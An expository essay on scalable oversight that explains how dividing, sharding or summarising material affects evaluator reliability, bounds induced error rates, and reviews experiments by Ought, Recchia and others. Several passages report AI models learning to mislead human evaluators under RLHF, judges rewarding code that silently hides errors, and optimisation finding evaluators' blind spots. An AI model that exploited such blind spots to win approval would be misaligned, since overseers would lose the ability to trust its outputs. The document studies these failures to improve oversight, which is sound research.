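# Decomposing or abstracting what AI evaluators judge, to keep them within their competence

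## Why evaluators are asked to judge pieces instead of the whole

Developers of AI systems rely on a person or another model to judge outputs such as answers, programs and reports. They use these verdicts to train the system, to grade it, or to decide whether to act on an output. Whoever gives the verdict is the *evaluator* (older papers write "overseer"). Some outputs are too long, too technical or too strange for the evaluator to judge well, and decomposition and abstraction are two remedies for that. Decomposition divides the material, or the questions about it, into parts that evaluators judge separately. Abstraction gives the evaluator a shorter or more general description in place of the material. In both cases, what one evaluator sees and judges at one time is a *piece*. The alternative is *undivided judgment*, in which one evaluator sees everything and gives every verdict.

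### How verdicts train and grade AI systems

A model that learns to play Go needs no evaluator, because a program can determine who won. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out that most useful tasks have no such automatic score. People supply the training signal instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also find human judgment at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to auditing AI systems.

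Models now do more and more of the judging because language models produce work faster than people can check it, as Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) observe in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research assistants, uses a judge model's scores directly in training. The judge receives the user's question, the assistant's whole report and a single criterion, such as whether the report contains a particular fact. It returns a whole number from 0 to 4. That number, divided by 4, goes into the assistant's reward, so each wrong score trains the assistant slightly in the wrong direction.

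Suppose that a town official with no engineering training asks such an assistant whether the town should change how it treats its drinking water. The assistant searches the web in many steps and writes a twenty-five-page report with ninety citations, which recommends the change. The official has to accept or reject it.

According to *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), these reports are hard to judge because they are long, are dense with information and call for specialist knowledge. Most of the reports Liu and colleagues collected are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a few exceed 10,000, so the official's is at the long end. Expert readers would cost too much at the scale that training requires, so most benchmarks use AI judges. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark because it was unclear how well those judges do on long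 reports.

### Why the verdicts go wrong

The official may run out of attention before opening all ninety citations. Voudouris and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

Evaluators may also lack expertise, which more time does not fix. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of judges who read a model's code but cannot tell whether or how it will run. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the worst cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Unclear criteria alone do little harm, since people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to state the rule. But when they judge whether a body of evidence supports a recommendation, which is also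 a fuzzy task, they make mistakes they do not notice.

The word "systematically" matters in that definition. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the evaluator as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, since the same person may answer differently on different occasions. Asking often enough averages out this random variation, but it doesn't remove an error that the evaluator makes every time, and training can make such an error worse. A model rewarded for approval learns whatever wins approval, which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe as behavior that "looks good" without being good. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the mistakes left after such training are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Models also make unfamiliar kinds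 of mistakes, such as Bowkis and colleagues' example of a research agent that names a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would hardly do that, so a reviewer looking for human mistakes could easily miss it.

In machine learning, *distribution shift* occurs when a system receives inputs outside the range it learned from, where its performance may collapse. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has found by searching for one the system gets wrong. The computer scientist Wei Dai has argued, in online discussions among alignment researchers, that people have both problems. Human intuitions formed on a narrow range of situations, and Dai suspects that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible inputs, which is hard to define and surrounded by a great deal of bad behavior. One of Dai's illustrations is a computer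 game that turns out to have evolved creatures that seem sentient, which raises the question of whether the player may shut it down, or may save it first and then shut it down with no plan ever to resume it. Most people will have a gut reaction, but nothing in their experience gives them reason to trust it. The adversarial problem bears more directly on AI, because a system that searches for whatever people most approve of is in effect also searching for their blind spots, and could find extremely persuasive but wrong arguments without anyone intending it to.

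Other participants thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and can often notice when they are out of their depth, and they have used explicit reasoning to cope well with a world very unlike the one in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but replied that both can err in the same direction and that the check seems unlikely to hold against a strong optimizer. The participants argued from analogy and examples rather than measurements, and they did not establish how small the sensible region is.

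A modest version of Dai's claim is enough to make the case for judging pieces. Every evaluator has a *reliable range*, the kinds of input on which somebody has shown the evaluator's error rate to be acceptably low. The official has read hundreds of budget papers and may be a good judge of them, but nobody knows how often the same official would accept a confident but wrong paragraph on water chemistry. An oversight procedure can push evaluators out of their reliable range if the mix of questions it sends them (the *induced distribution*) differs from the mix they ordinarily meet (the *natural distribution*).

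### Dividing the material, dividing the verdicts, describing the material

The remedy is to change what evaluators judge so that they can judge it reliably. The study of how to supervise AI on work that people cannot efficiently judge is called scalable oversight, or "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. AISI describes its central idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is dependable. Three operations do this, and they are easy to confuse because all of them leave the evaluator with a smaller job.

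A flaw in the official's report illustrates the differences. Page 9 gives a modest estimate of the cost per household, based on a study of towns with modern pipes. Page 21, in a passage on the town's history, mentions that most of the local pipes are eighty years old. Both statements are accurate, but together they mean that the estimate is unreliable for this town.

The official could *divide the material*, giving each of twenty-five helpers one page and the sources it cites, so that each has a short job and can do it carefully. But no helper sees both page 9 and page 21, so all twenty-five can truthfully report that they found nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues propose a more flexible version for questions about something too large for one person to read, such as a hundred-page design document. The person looks at small parts as needed and keeps splitting the question until the remaining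 questions depend only on isolated facts. Christiano and colleagues qualify this with "hopefully," and the caution is reasonable because nobody will look for page 21 unless someone thinks to ask about the pipes. The extreme case is a *low-bandwidth evaluator*, who may see only inputs from a small fixed set, such as a few words at a time.

*Dividing the verdicts* leaves the report in one piece. The official writes sixty questions about it (is the cost estimate sound? do the cited studies exist?) and gives each of fifteen judges the complete report and four of the questions. Akinwande and colleagues call this *sharding*. They partition the *K* decisions an output needs into *S* groups and give each group to a separate call to the judge model, along with all the evidence. With equal groups, the *decision load*, or the number of verdicts one judge gives at a time, falls from *K* to *K*/*S*, here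 from sixty to four. *DEEPRUBRIC* reduces the load to one by using a single criterion per call. The judge with the cost question can now compare page 9 with page 21. But that judge still has to read all twenty-five pages, so dividing the verdicts does little to help an evaluator who struggled with the report's length or its chemistry.

The official could instead *replace the material with a description* by asking another model for a one-page summary in plain language. This would remove both the length and the jargon. A good summary might even put the cost and the old pipes in neighboring sentences, but a poor one would omit the pipes, because local history looks like the first thing to cut. The official could not tell which kind of summary they had just by reading it. Abstraction therefore raises the question of whether the description is faithful, and someone has to look at the original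 to answer it.

Decomposition and abstraction can be combined. A helper who gets one page and a summary of the other twenty-four has a fair chance of asking about the pipes if the summary mentions them.

### Two conditions for success

For any of these to work better than judging the whole at once, each piece must be easier to judge than the whole, which in practice means that the evaluator can judge it reliably. Correct verdicts on all the pieces must also imply the correct answer to the official's original question.

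Cutting a report into pieces does not by itself meet the first condition. A sentence on how a disinfectant reacts with lead is no clearer than the whole report to somebody who never studied chemistry. Judging it becomes easier if the question also changes, for instance to whether the study cited for the sentence contains the figure given, which the official can check by opening the study. But a report could pass this test on every line and still recommend the wrong thing. The two conditions conflict here, because the questions that anybody can answer tend to settle less. The question that would settle the matter, whether these studies support the conclusion about this town, is about as hard as it was before the cutting.

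The second condition can fail when a fault lies between two pieces rather than in either one, as with the old pipes. Bowkis and colleagues describe another way it can fail, in safety assessments of advanced AI, where researchers combine many findings into one estimate of risk. Even if each finding is correct within its stated uncertainty, the estimate may be badly wrong, because findings that share assumptions and methods tend to be wrong together. The official's report might cite five studies that each found the new treatment safe. If all five relied on the same laboratory's measurements, they are worth little more than one, and a helper who sees only one study can't notice this. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a hard task into easier ones could give a better training signal. They doubt the existing schemes because none has a good way to combine correlated evidence. This problem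 concerns the second condition and would remain even if the pieces were easy to judge.

### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many workers who each see only a small part of a problem can together do hard intellectual work. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research group Ought, introduces it with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes at a computer can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but cannot learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a question in it. The person can, however, delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes each, and each copy can delegate to 100 more. The second layer alone has 10,000 workers and provides 2,500 hours of thought, though no worker in it thinks for more than fifteen minutes. Ought wanted to know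 which problems can be solved through such small and mostly context-free contributions, from workers "who don't know the big picture". A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook looks like a hard case, because a reader normally reaches it after weeks of easier exercises, and the workers would have to write down for one another whatever a reader learns in those weeks.

*Iterated amplification* turns the same idea into a method of training. Christiano and colleagues start with a person and a model that at first answers at random. The person breaks a question into subquestions, gets the model's answer to each, and uses these to compose an answer to the original. The model then trains to predict the person's answers. Its early help is worthless, so it learns only the simple answers that the person can give alone. The person can then use the model to answer slightly harder questions by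 breaking them into simple ones, the model learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) adds that developers may also train systems to find good subquestions and to combine the answers. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would have answered. It need not reason in pieces itself, because the division served only to produce training data. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage because, they acknowledge, solving the parts of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

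Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the model compare usefulness, cost and risks, each of which divides further, down to average waiting times and the interest on construction debt. The person still has to decide how much money a given gain in reliability is worth, and no subanswer settles that. For training, Christiano and colleagues only need the person with several copies of the model to do better than one copy alone. If ten copies together do 10% better, the model already has something to learn from. But the town official makes one decision, with no later rounds to improve it, and a verdict 10% better than a poor one may still be poor.

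## Measuring what an evaluator judges reliably

An evaluator's error rate depends on the mix of questions it judges. The town official may misjudge 1% of budget questions and a third of chemistry questions, so the official's overall error rate rises with the share of chemistry questions. Anyone testing whether an evaluator can reliably judge a set of pieces must therefore first choose which mix of questions to measure on. The mix that people ordinarily meet can give a badly misleading answer, even though it is the obvious choice.

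### Errors on a fraction ε of questions

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at AISI, models the evaluator as a function *H*: *X* → Δ*Y*, where *X* is the set of possible questions and Δ*Y* is the set of probability distributions over the possible answers *Y*. If *H* favors a wrong answer to some question, asking the evaluator again does not help.

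Irving then assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. The assumption doesn't specify which questions *H* gets wrong, which is realistic, because developers who knew could deal with those errors in other ways. Irving wanted an assumption that is plausible in advance, that experiments can verify, and that theorists can build on. Irving used this one to sketch a debate protocol that tolerates errors in a fraction ε of *H*'s answers.

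*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe to use. The argument relies on a similar assumption, that human judgments have "bounded systematic error". If a model stands in for the human judges, its verdicts must also stay close to theirs. A developer with an AI judge therefore has to measure both how far the model's verdicts differ from people's and how far people's verdicts differ from the truth, because a model that agrees with people 99% of the time can still repeat nearly all their mistakes.

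### Why the questions change

Irving warns that the assumption is misleading until somebody specifies the distribution μ. It could be the natural distribution of questions or the distribution induced by the procedure, and Irving expects these to be "super different". Evaluators who are seldom wrong on natural questions may be wrong on most of the questions a procedure sends them if it concentrates on a small, unusual part of the natural distribution.

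Cutting material into pieces is enough to change the mix of cases the evaluator judges. For example, people don't ordinarily ask the official whether one sentence about chlorine follows from another. Training changes the mix further, and tends to shift it toward cases the evaluator gets wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training a language model with an imperfect reward and with an oracle reward that tracked correctness, on both question answering and programming. The imperfect reward raised the evaluators' false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs they accept) much more than the oracle reward did. The model became more correct under the oracle reward, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The oracle-trained model's explanations in the question-answering task were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". So part of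 the approval a model gains in ordinary training seems to come from persuading people of wrong answers.

AI judges have the same weakness. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Zhou in which a judge model passed more and more answers as training went on, while true accuracy stayed flat. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to reason step by step about the answer it was given, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. However, a system trained against the commit-first judge converges on whatever the judge would have answered, including its mistakes, so the protection is limited by how well the judge can do the task.

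*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example of such a mistake. A program had production credentials written into its code and silently discarded every error. The judge model understood the error handling, praised it as defensive and gave the program four out of five. Such leniency shifts scores in a consistent direction, so a system trained on the judge's scores can learn to write more programs that hide their errors.

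### How far the error rate can rise

A short calculation puts a limit on the damage. Write μ(*x*) for the natural frequency of question *x*, and ν(*x*) for its frequency among the questions that the procedure sends. Let *E* be the set of questions that the evaluator gets wrong, so that μ(*E*) ≤ ε. Suppose the procedure makes no question more than ρ times as frequent as it naturally is, which means that ν(*x*) ≤ ρμ(*x*) for every *x*. Adding up over the questions in *E* gives:

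ν(*E*) = Σ ν(*x*) ≤ ρ Σ μ(*x*) = ρμ(*E*) ≤ ρε

The error rate on the questions actually sent is therefore at most ρε.

Now suppose that the official misjudges 1% of natural questions and that the procedure draws half its questions from that 1%. Those questions become 50 times as frequent (0.5 divided by 0.01), so ρ is 50 and the bound is 50 × 1% = 50%. The official does get half of the procedure's questions wrong, which is no better than chance if they are yes-or-no questions, even though the official is exactly as competent as before.

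This argument keeps the induced error rate under 5% only if the procedure makes no question more than five times as frequent. That is hard to promise, because some pieces never come up naturally, in which case no finite ρ exists. Hardly any question about a report recurs word for word, so a developer would also have to estimate ρ for whole kinds of question. Suppose questions of the form "does the cited study contain this figure?" grow from 10% of the mix to 30%. The developer would estimate ρ = 3, which is correct only if the figures are as easy to check as before. An assistant whose training rewards getting past the official may drift toward figures that do appear in the cited study but mean something else there. The estimate would still be 3, but the bound would no longer hold.

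### Auditing the pieces that evaluators receive

It is safer to measure errors on the induced distribution itself. Irving notes that developers always know this distribution, because they can read it from the behavior of the trained systems, whereas they may not know the natural one. An audit could go as follows:

1. Log every piece that the procedure sends, exactly as the evaluator sees it, together with the verdict.
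2. Draw a random sample from the log. Test questions that somebody made up for the purpose won't do, because they come from a different distribution.
3. Pay experts to answer the sampled questions slowly, with all the original material at hand and without seeing the evaluator's verdict.
4. Give the same questions to other evaluators of similar skill, but let them see the whole output. Score both groups against the experts.

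The experts need all the material because otherwise they might approve the cost estimate on page 9 for the same reason as the official's helpers, who never saw the remark about old pipes on page 21. The evaluators in the last step read the whole document, so their error rate can be compared with that of helpers who read only one page. If helpers get 4% of questions wrong with one page and 12% wrong with all twenty-five, dividing the document made the questions easier. If both groups get 12% wrong, the difficulty was probably in the chemistry, and reading less didn't help.

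Expert answers are expensive, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the experts check 300 pieces and find no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. If they find 10 errors in 200 pieces, the estimated rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

The audit should count wrongly accepted pieces separately from wrongly rejected ones. If 95% of pieces are sound, an evaluator who accepts everything is right 95% of the time but catches none of the flawed ones. The audit should also measure each kind of piece separately, since an overall error rate of 5% could be 1% on citations and 30% on chemistry. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes this approach to AI judges. It includes a judge's true and false positive rates in its estimate of how good the outputs are, and lets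 these rates differ between regions of the output space.

An evaluator's reliability also depends on working conditions. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on Irving's post, argued that human error needs a much more complex theory, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and because their errors vary with individual skill and the task. AISI describes a related problem, that human auditors of AI systems may find it hard to stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything they see is fine. Testing an expert in an unhurried session would miss both effects, which is a reason to sample verdicts from the real log. The measurement also goes out of date, because each further round of training changes the outputs and therefore the pieces the evaluator judges.

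### When nobody has the answers

All this requires experts who know the right answers. In a reply to Irving, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could ever verify ε when many of the questions people would want to ask evaluators have no source of true answers to compare against.

Irving offered two responses. People can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more on larger teams with more expertise and time. If they also know μ, which Irving said is hard to determine, this gives them "some purchase on ε". Otherwise, developers could set ε by raising the share of errors that the protocol tolerates until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it a bit. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing", and it provides no evidence that the evaluators stay within the chosen tolerance.

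Spending more is the better answer, and the audit above relies on it, using the log for μ. But it measures disagreement with a better-resourced panel, which equals error only where the panel is right. A panel of chemists would correct the official's mistakes about chlorine. But if the whole field trusts a flawed laboratory method, the panel and the official will agree, and the audit will count no error. Dai's objection seems right about such questions. AISI's agenda sets them aside because it assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it immediately.

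Researchers can at least test procedures on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that are easy for experts and hard for everyone else, and research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. The *safety case sketch* suggests mathematics, where researchers can compare human judgment with proven results, but warns that accuracy there may not generalize to fields without such results. In those fields, developers can look for known biases in human judgment, but there may be others that nobody has identified. The sketch also leaves open how low a systematic error rate has to be.

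Decomposition doesn't always produce questions with definite answers either. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of asking how relevant one experiment is to whether the next AI system is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. This question is only one piece of a larger safety assessment, but a human still has to weigh the evidence to answer it. They consider it an open question whether such pieces are easier to judge than the whole in AI alignment research.

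### What evaluators already know, and what they already believe

Even with a good answer key, an experiment can overstate what a procedure does. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues credited strategies such as cross-examining the model, but the transcripts suggest that these strategies helped less than they thought. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and accuracy was highest among those who sent none. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer.

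Recchia and colleagues think that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy could make an oversight procedure look more effective than it is. For example, a person who knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest would score 65%. If the model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows them, that person could score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79% by answering what they know and copying the model on the rest, without evaluating any arguments. The advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, which is the situation for which people want oversight procedures.

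The transcripts don't prove that this happened. Harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern even among people who questioned the model carefully. But the pattern didn't appear in the experiment's other task, which gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. Nobody could know those answers beforehand, so the simple strategy would not have helped.

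Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, from contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

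In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was, then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer. Everyone then revised their estimate, researched online for about 20 minutes without AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer.

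On average, doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, which is when checking mattered. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support for its answer. One who had followed the research questions wrote that the "only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

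This matters for decomposition because the research questions replace "is this answer right?" with six smaller questions that a layperson can look up. For the twelve problems that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its questions were likely to steer a non-expert toward the right answer. Looking up the rest could reveal no problem even if the answer was wrong, and participants seem to have counted those results in the answer's favor. The official runs the same risk if their assistant chooses which sixty questions to ask about its own report.

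The experiments used simple procedures, lay judges and models that are now old, and Recchia and colleagues do not take the results as evidence against scalable oversight in general. They recommend comparing any oversight procedure with simply deferring to the model. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight procedure had done better than people who were just shown a frontier model's preferred answer. For an audit, this means asking evaluators what they believe before they see the output, and reporting results separately for questions the evaluators could not already answer.

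### Sending each item to a person or a model

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer could use whichever is more reliable on each item. This requires predicting reliability for each item. Most work so far uses the model's confidence to do this, and sends items to people when the model's confidence is low. The gain in accuracy over using the model alone is the share of items sent to people multiplied by how much more accurate people are than the model on those items.

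Bridgers and colleagues made fact-checking more accurate by giving people the sentences on which an AI rater was least confident. A search-equipped AI rated each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model 50 times, and the level of agreement among its ratings served as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because Bridgers and colleagues chose the threshold from among those that did best on the same sentences.

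The human majority was wrong on 19.4% of all the sentences (the natural error rate) and on 28.7% of those that routing sent to it (the induced error rate). Each routed sentence became about 6.9 times as frequent as in the full set, so the ρε bound exceeds 100%, and only measurement could show that the actual increase was moderate. It was moderate because routing selected sentences that were hard for the AI, and these were only somewhat harder for people.

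AI assistance then raised the routed total to 91.3%, but only when raters saw search results and quoted evidence without the AI's verdict. Raters who saw the AI's label, explanation and confidence relied on the AI too much. Even the evidence stopped helping as raters improved with practice.

On broader sets of tasks, the gain has mostly disappeared. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,586 items, including exam questions, long documents and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the test items and the best routing method on 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so routing could improve accuracy only a little. On the items where the model was least confident, people scored 28.4% and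 the model 37.7%, the reverse of what Bridgers and colleagues found. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

Shi and colleagues chose safety-related tasks on which both people and the model make mistakes, which left more room for improvement. Across 3,957 items, people scored 62.5% and the model 65.3%, and a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing, even the best routing policy for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Showing raters three candidate answers from the model made them less useful as a check on it, as their accuracy on items the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

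I would put the difference down mainly to the signal.

A router can benefit from human correction only in cases it can identify in advance, and when a model is confidently wrong, its confidence doesn't indicate that a person should check. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a lie detector to flag suspicious responses while people label training data.

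Routing can also work on subtasks rather than whole items. Xu and colleagues had the model split each of 191 low-confidence items into about nine subtasks on average, and sent people the roughly 20% on which the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual questions that call for web searches, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions, though each of these figures is based on few items. Accuracy did not change on the three deception datasets. There the model split up the subject matter of the conversation, turning a chat about gardening into a set of questions about gardening, and none of the subtasks concerned whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

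## Splitting an argument or solution into steps for separate judges

An expert can set out an argument as a *claim tree*, in which subclaims support a main claim, and further subclaims or quotations support those subclaims. People who know little about the subject can then judge one step each. Their task is easier than in factored cognition generally, because the expert has already divided up the problem and they only have to notice when a step is bad.

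### Forty-nine arguments about film reviews

Ought tried this in an experiment it reported in January 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. The expert then built a tree in support of the claim, even if they believed it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, attacked each step using only quotations from the review.

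Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw the claim alone. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals. At depth 2, the expert added subclaims between the main claim and the quotations. The resulting trees had an average of 4.2 steps, and each judge saw only one step. Some judges read the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. In a debate, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before picking a winner.

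Ought analyzed 2,722 judgments from 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. At least four people judged each step. Ought called a step valid if a chosen percentile of their estimates was above a chosen threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of the estimates 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. Ought rejected the whole tree if any step failed this test, so every added step was another chance to reject a sound argument.

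In the table of results, *precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, and *recall* is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

| Version | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, best setting | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1, best setting | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2, best setting | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
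| Depth 2, other setting | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Depth 2, other setting | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2, other setting | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The depth-0 judges could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50% for both, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. The judges' results at greater depth therefore came from the arguments rather than from prior knowledge, which was the weak point of the experiment that Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed.

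The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method would do on new trees, because Ought chose its settings after seeing the data. Ought cared most about keeping false claims out, so for each depth it picked the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The first three rows therefore show the best the method could have done on these trees. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 0.51. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is also tiny. Each accepted eleven claims, of which two were false at depth 1 and one at depth 2, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read. Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ.

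In the best depth-2 setting, the most doubtful judge of each step more or less decides. That worked because judges were inclined to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the expert had written the claim to be false. But the lowest of ten estimates is usually lower than the lowest of four, and Ought didn't keep the number of judges constant, so there is no reason to expect a threshold of 23% to suit another experiment. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which is why moderate-looking settings did little better than rejecting everything.

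The step scores partly distinguished false trees from true ones. With the 25th percentile as the measure, nine false trees contained a step that scored below 25%, compared with only one true tree. The other sixteen false trees had no step that scored that low.

Ought had no group of ordinary judges who read the whole review and the whole argument, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much accuracy was lost by splitting the task. Such judges would presumably have done well, since the experts chose claims that a full reading settles with 90% confidence. The reviews stood in for texts far too long for any judge to read, so doing worse than a full reading would not by itself count against the procedure. But even at the best setting, it rejected more than half of the true claims, on texts about a page long. The claims were also favorable to the procedure, because Ought's employees wrote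 them, the same person wrote each claim and its tree, and the instructions were to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support.

### What the judges missed

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Nine false claims passed. In eight of them, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight (mostly the same ones) individual steps were still too complex.

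One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. Four subclaims supported it: the reviewer emphasized the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasized its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. These don't establish the claim, because the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connects the excitement to the politics. Judges didn't notice the gap. The rebutter couldn't point it out either, because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no passage in the review states that the argument has left something out.

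Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three false acceptances, because a short quotation can mislead without its context. Badly chosen rebuttals contributed to only two. The rebutters mostly seem to have had no way to express the objection.

The procedure also rejected twelve true claims. In six cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation conveys as much as the full description. In five cases, it was unclear whether the claim was true. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections, so some of the low recall is due to poorly built trees, which practice might fix.

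Ought proposed larger trees, better quality control and rebuttals in the form of claims, but had not tried any of them. It hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth, and that a depth-5 tree could eventually support claims about entire collections of books. Wei Dai later commented on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the results didn't seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the work after finding no further update.

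### One reader who keeps all the pieces

Splitting a solution works better when the judge can see all the pieces. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked programmers to repair faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written to contest problems. Some programmers received the original program, while others received a version that a model had split into small functions, each with a description of its subtask. The split version had to produce the same outputs as the original on the test cases, to ensure that splitting neither fixed the fault nor added one.

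There are many ways to split a program, and Wen and colleagues wanted a measure of which ones help. They called it *assistive value*:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(*t*) d*t*

Here eval(*t*) is the share of test cases that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time *t*, and *T* is the time allowed. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until the person finds the fault, and all of them afterwards. A split that lets the person find the fault after 10 minutes of an hour scores 10 × 0.4 + 50 × 1 = 54, while one that lets them find it only after 50 minutes scores 50 × 0.4 + 10 × 1 = 30. Wen and colleagues scored several splits this way, asked the programmers what had helped or hindered them, and gave a model five contrasting pairs as examples. The model then criticized a first attempt at splitting a new program, wrote revised splits, and chose among them.

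The study used 30 programmers and 177 hours of work. Eleven were experts, including six medalists in national or international olympiads. On 30 test problems, experts fully repaired 56.7% of programs without help and 90% with it. Non-experts improved from 30% to 63.3%, slightly above the experts' rate without help. With help, non-experts needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach the same average test score. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems.

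Wen and colleagues' examples suggest why. In one, the model had put two special cases into separate functions, `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles`. Seeing the two side by side, people quickly realized that a third was missing. In another, a function called `toggle_single_door` made it obvious that the program handled each door separately, although the doors in the problem affect one another. Ought's judges overlooked faults of this kind. A judge who saw only `toggle_single_door` might have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault lies in how that function relates to the problem. Splitting the program into functions helped here because people could see its structure and also knew what the program was for.

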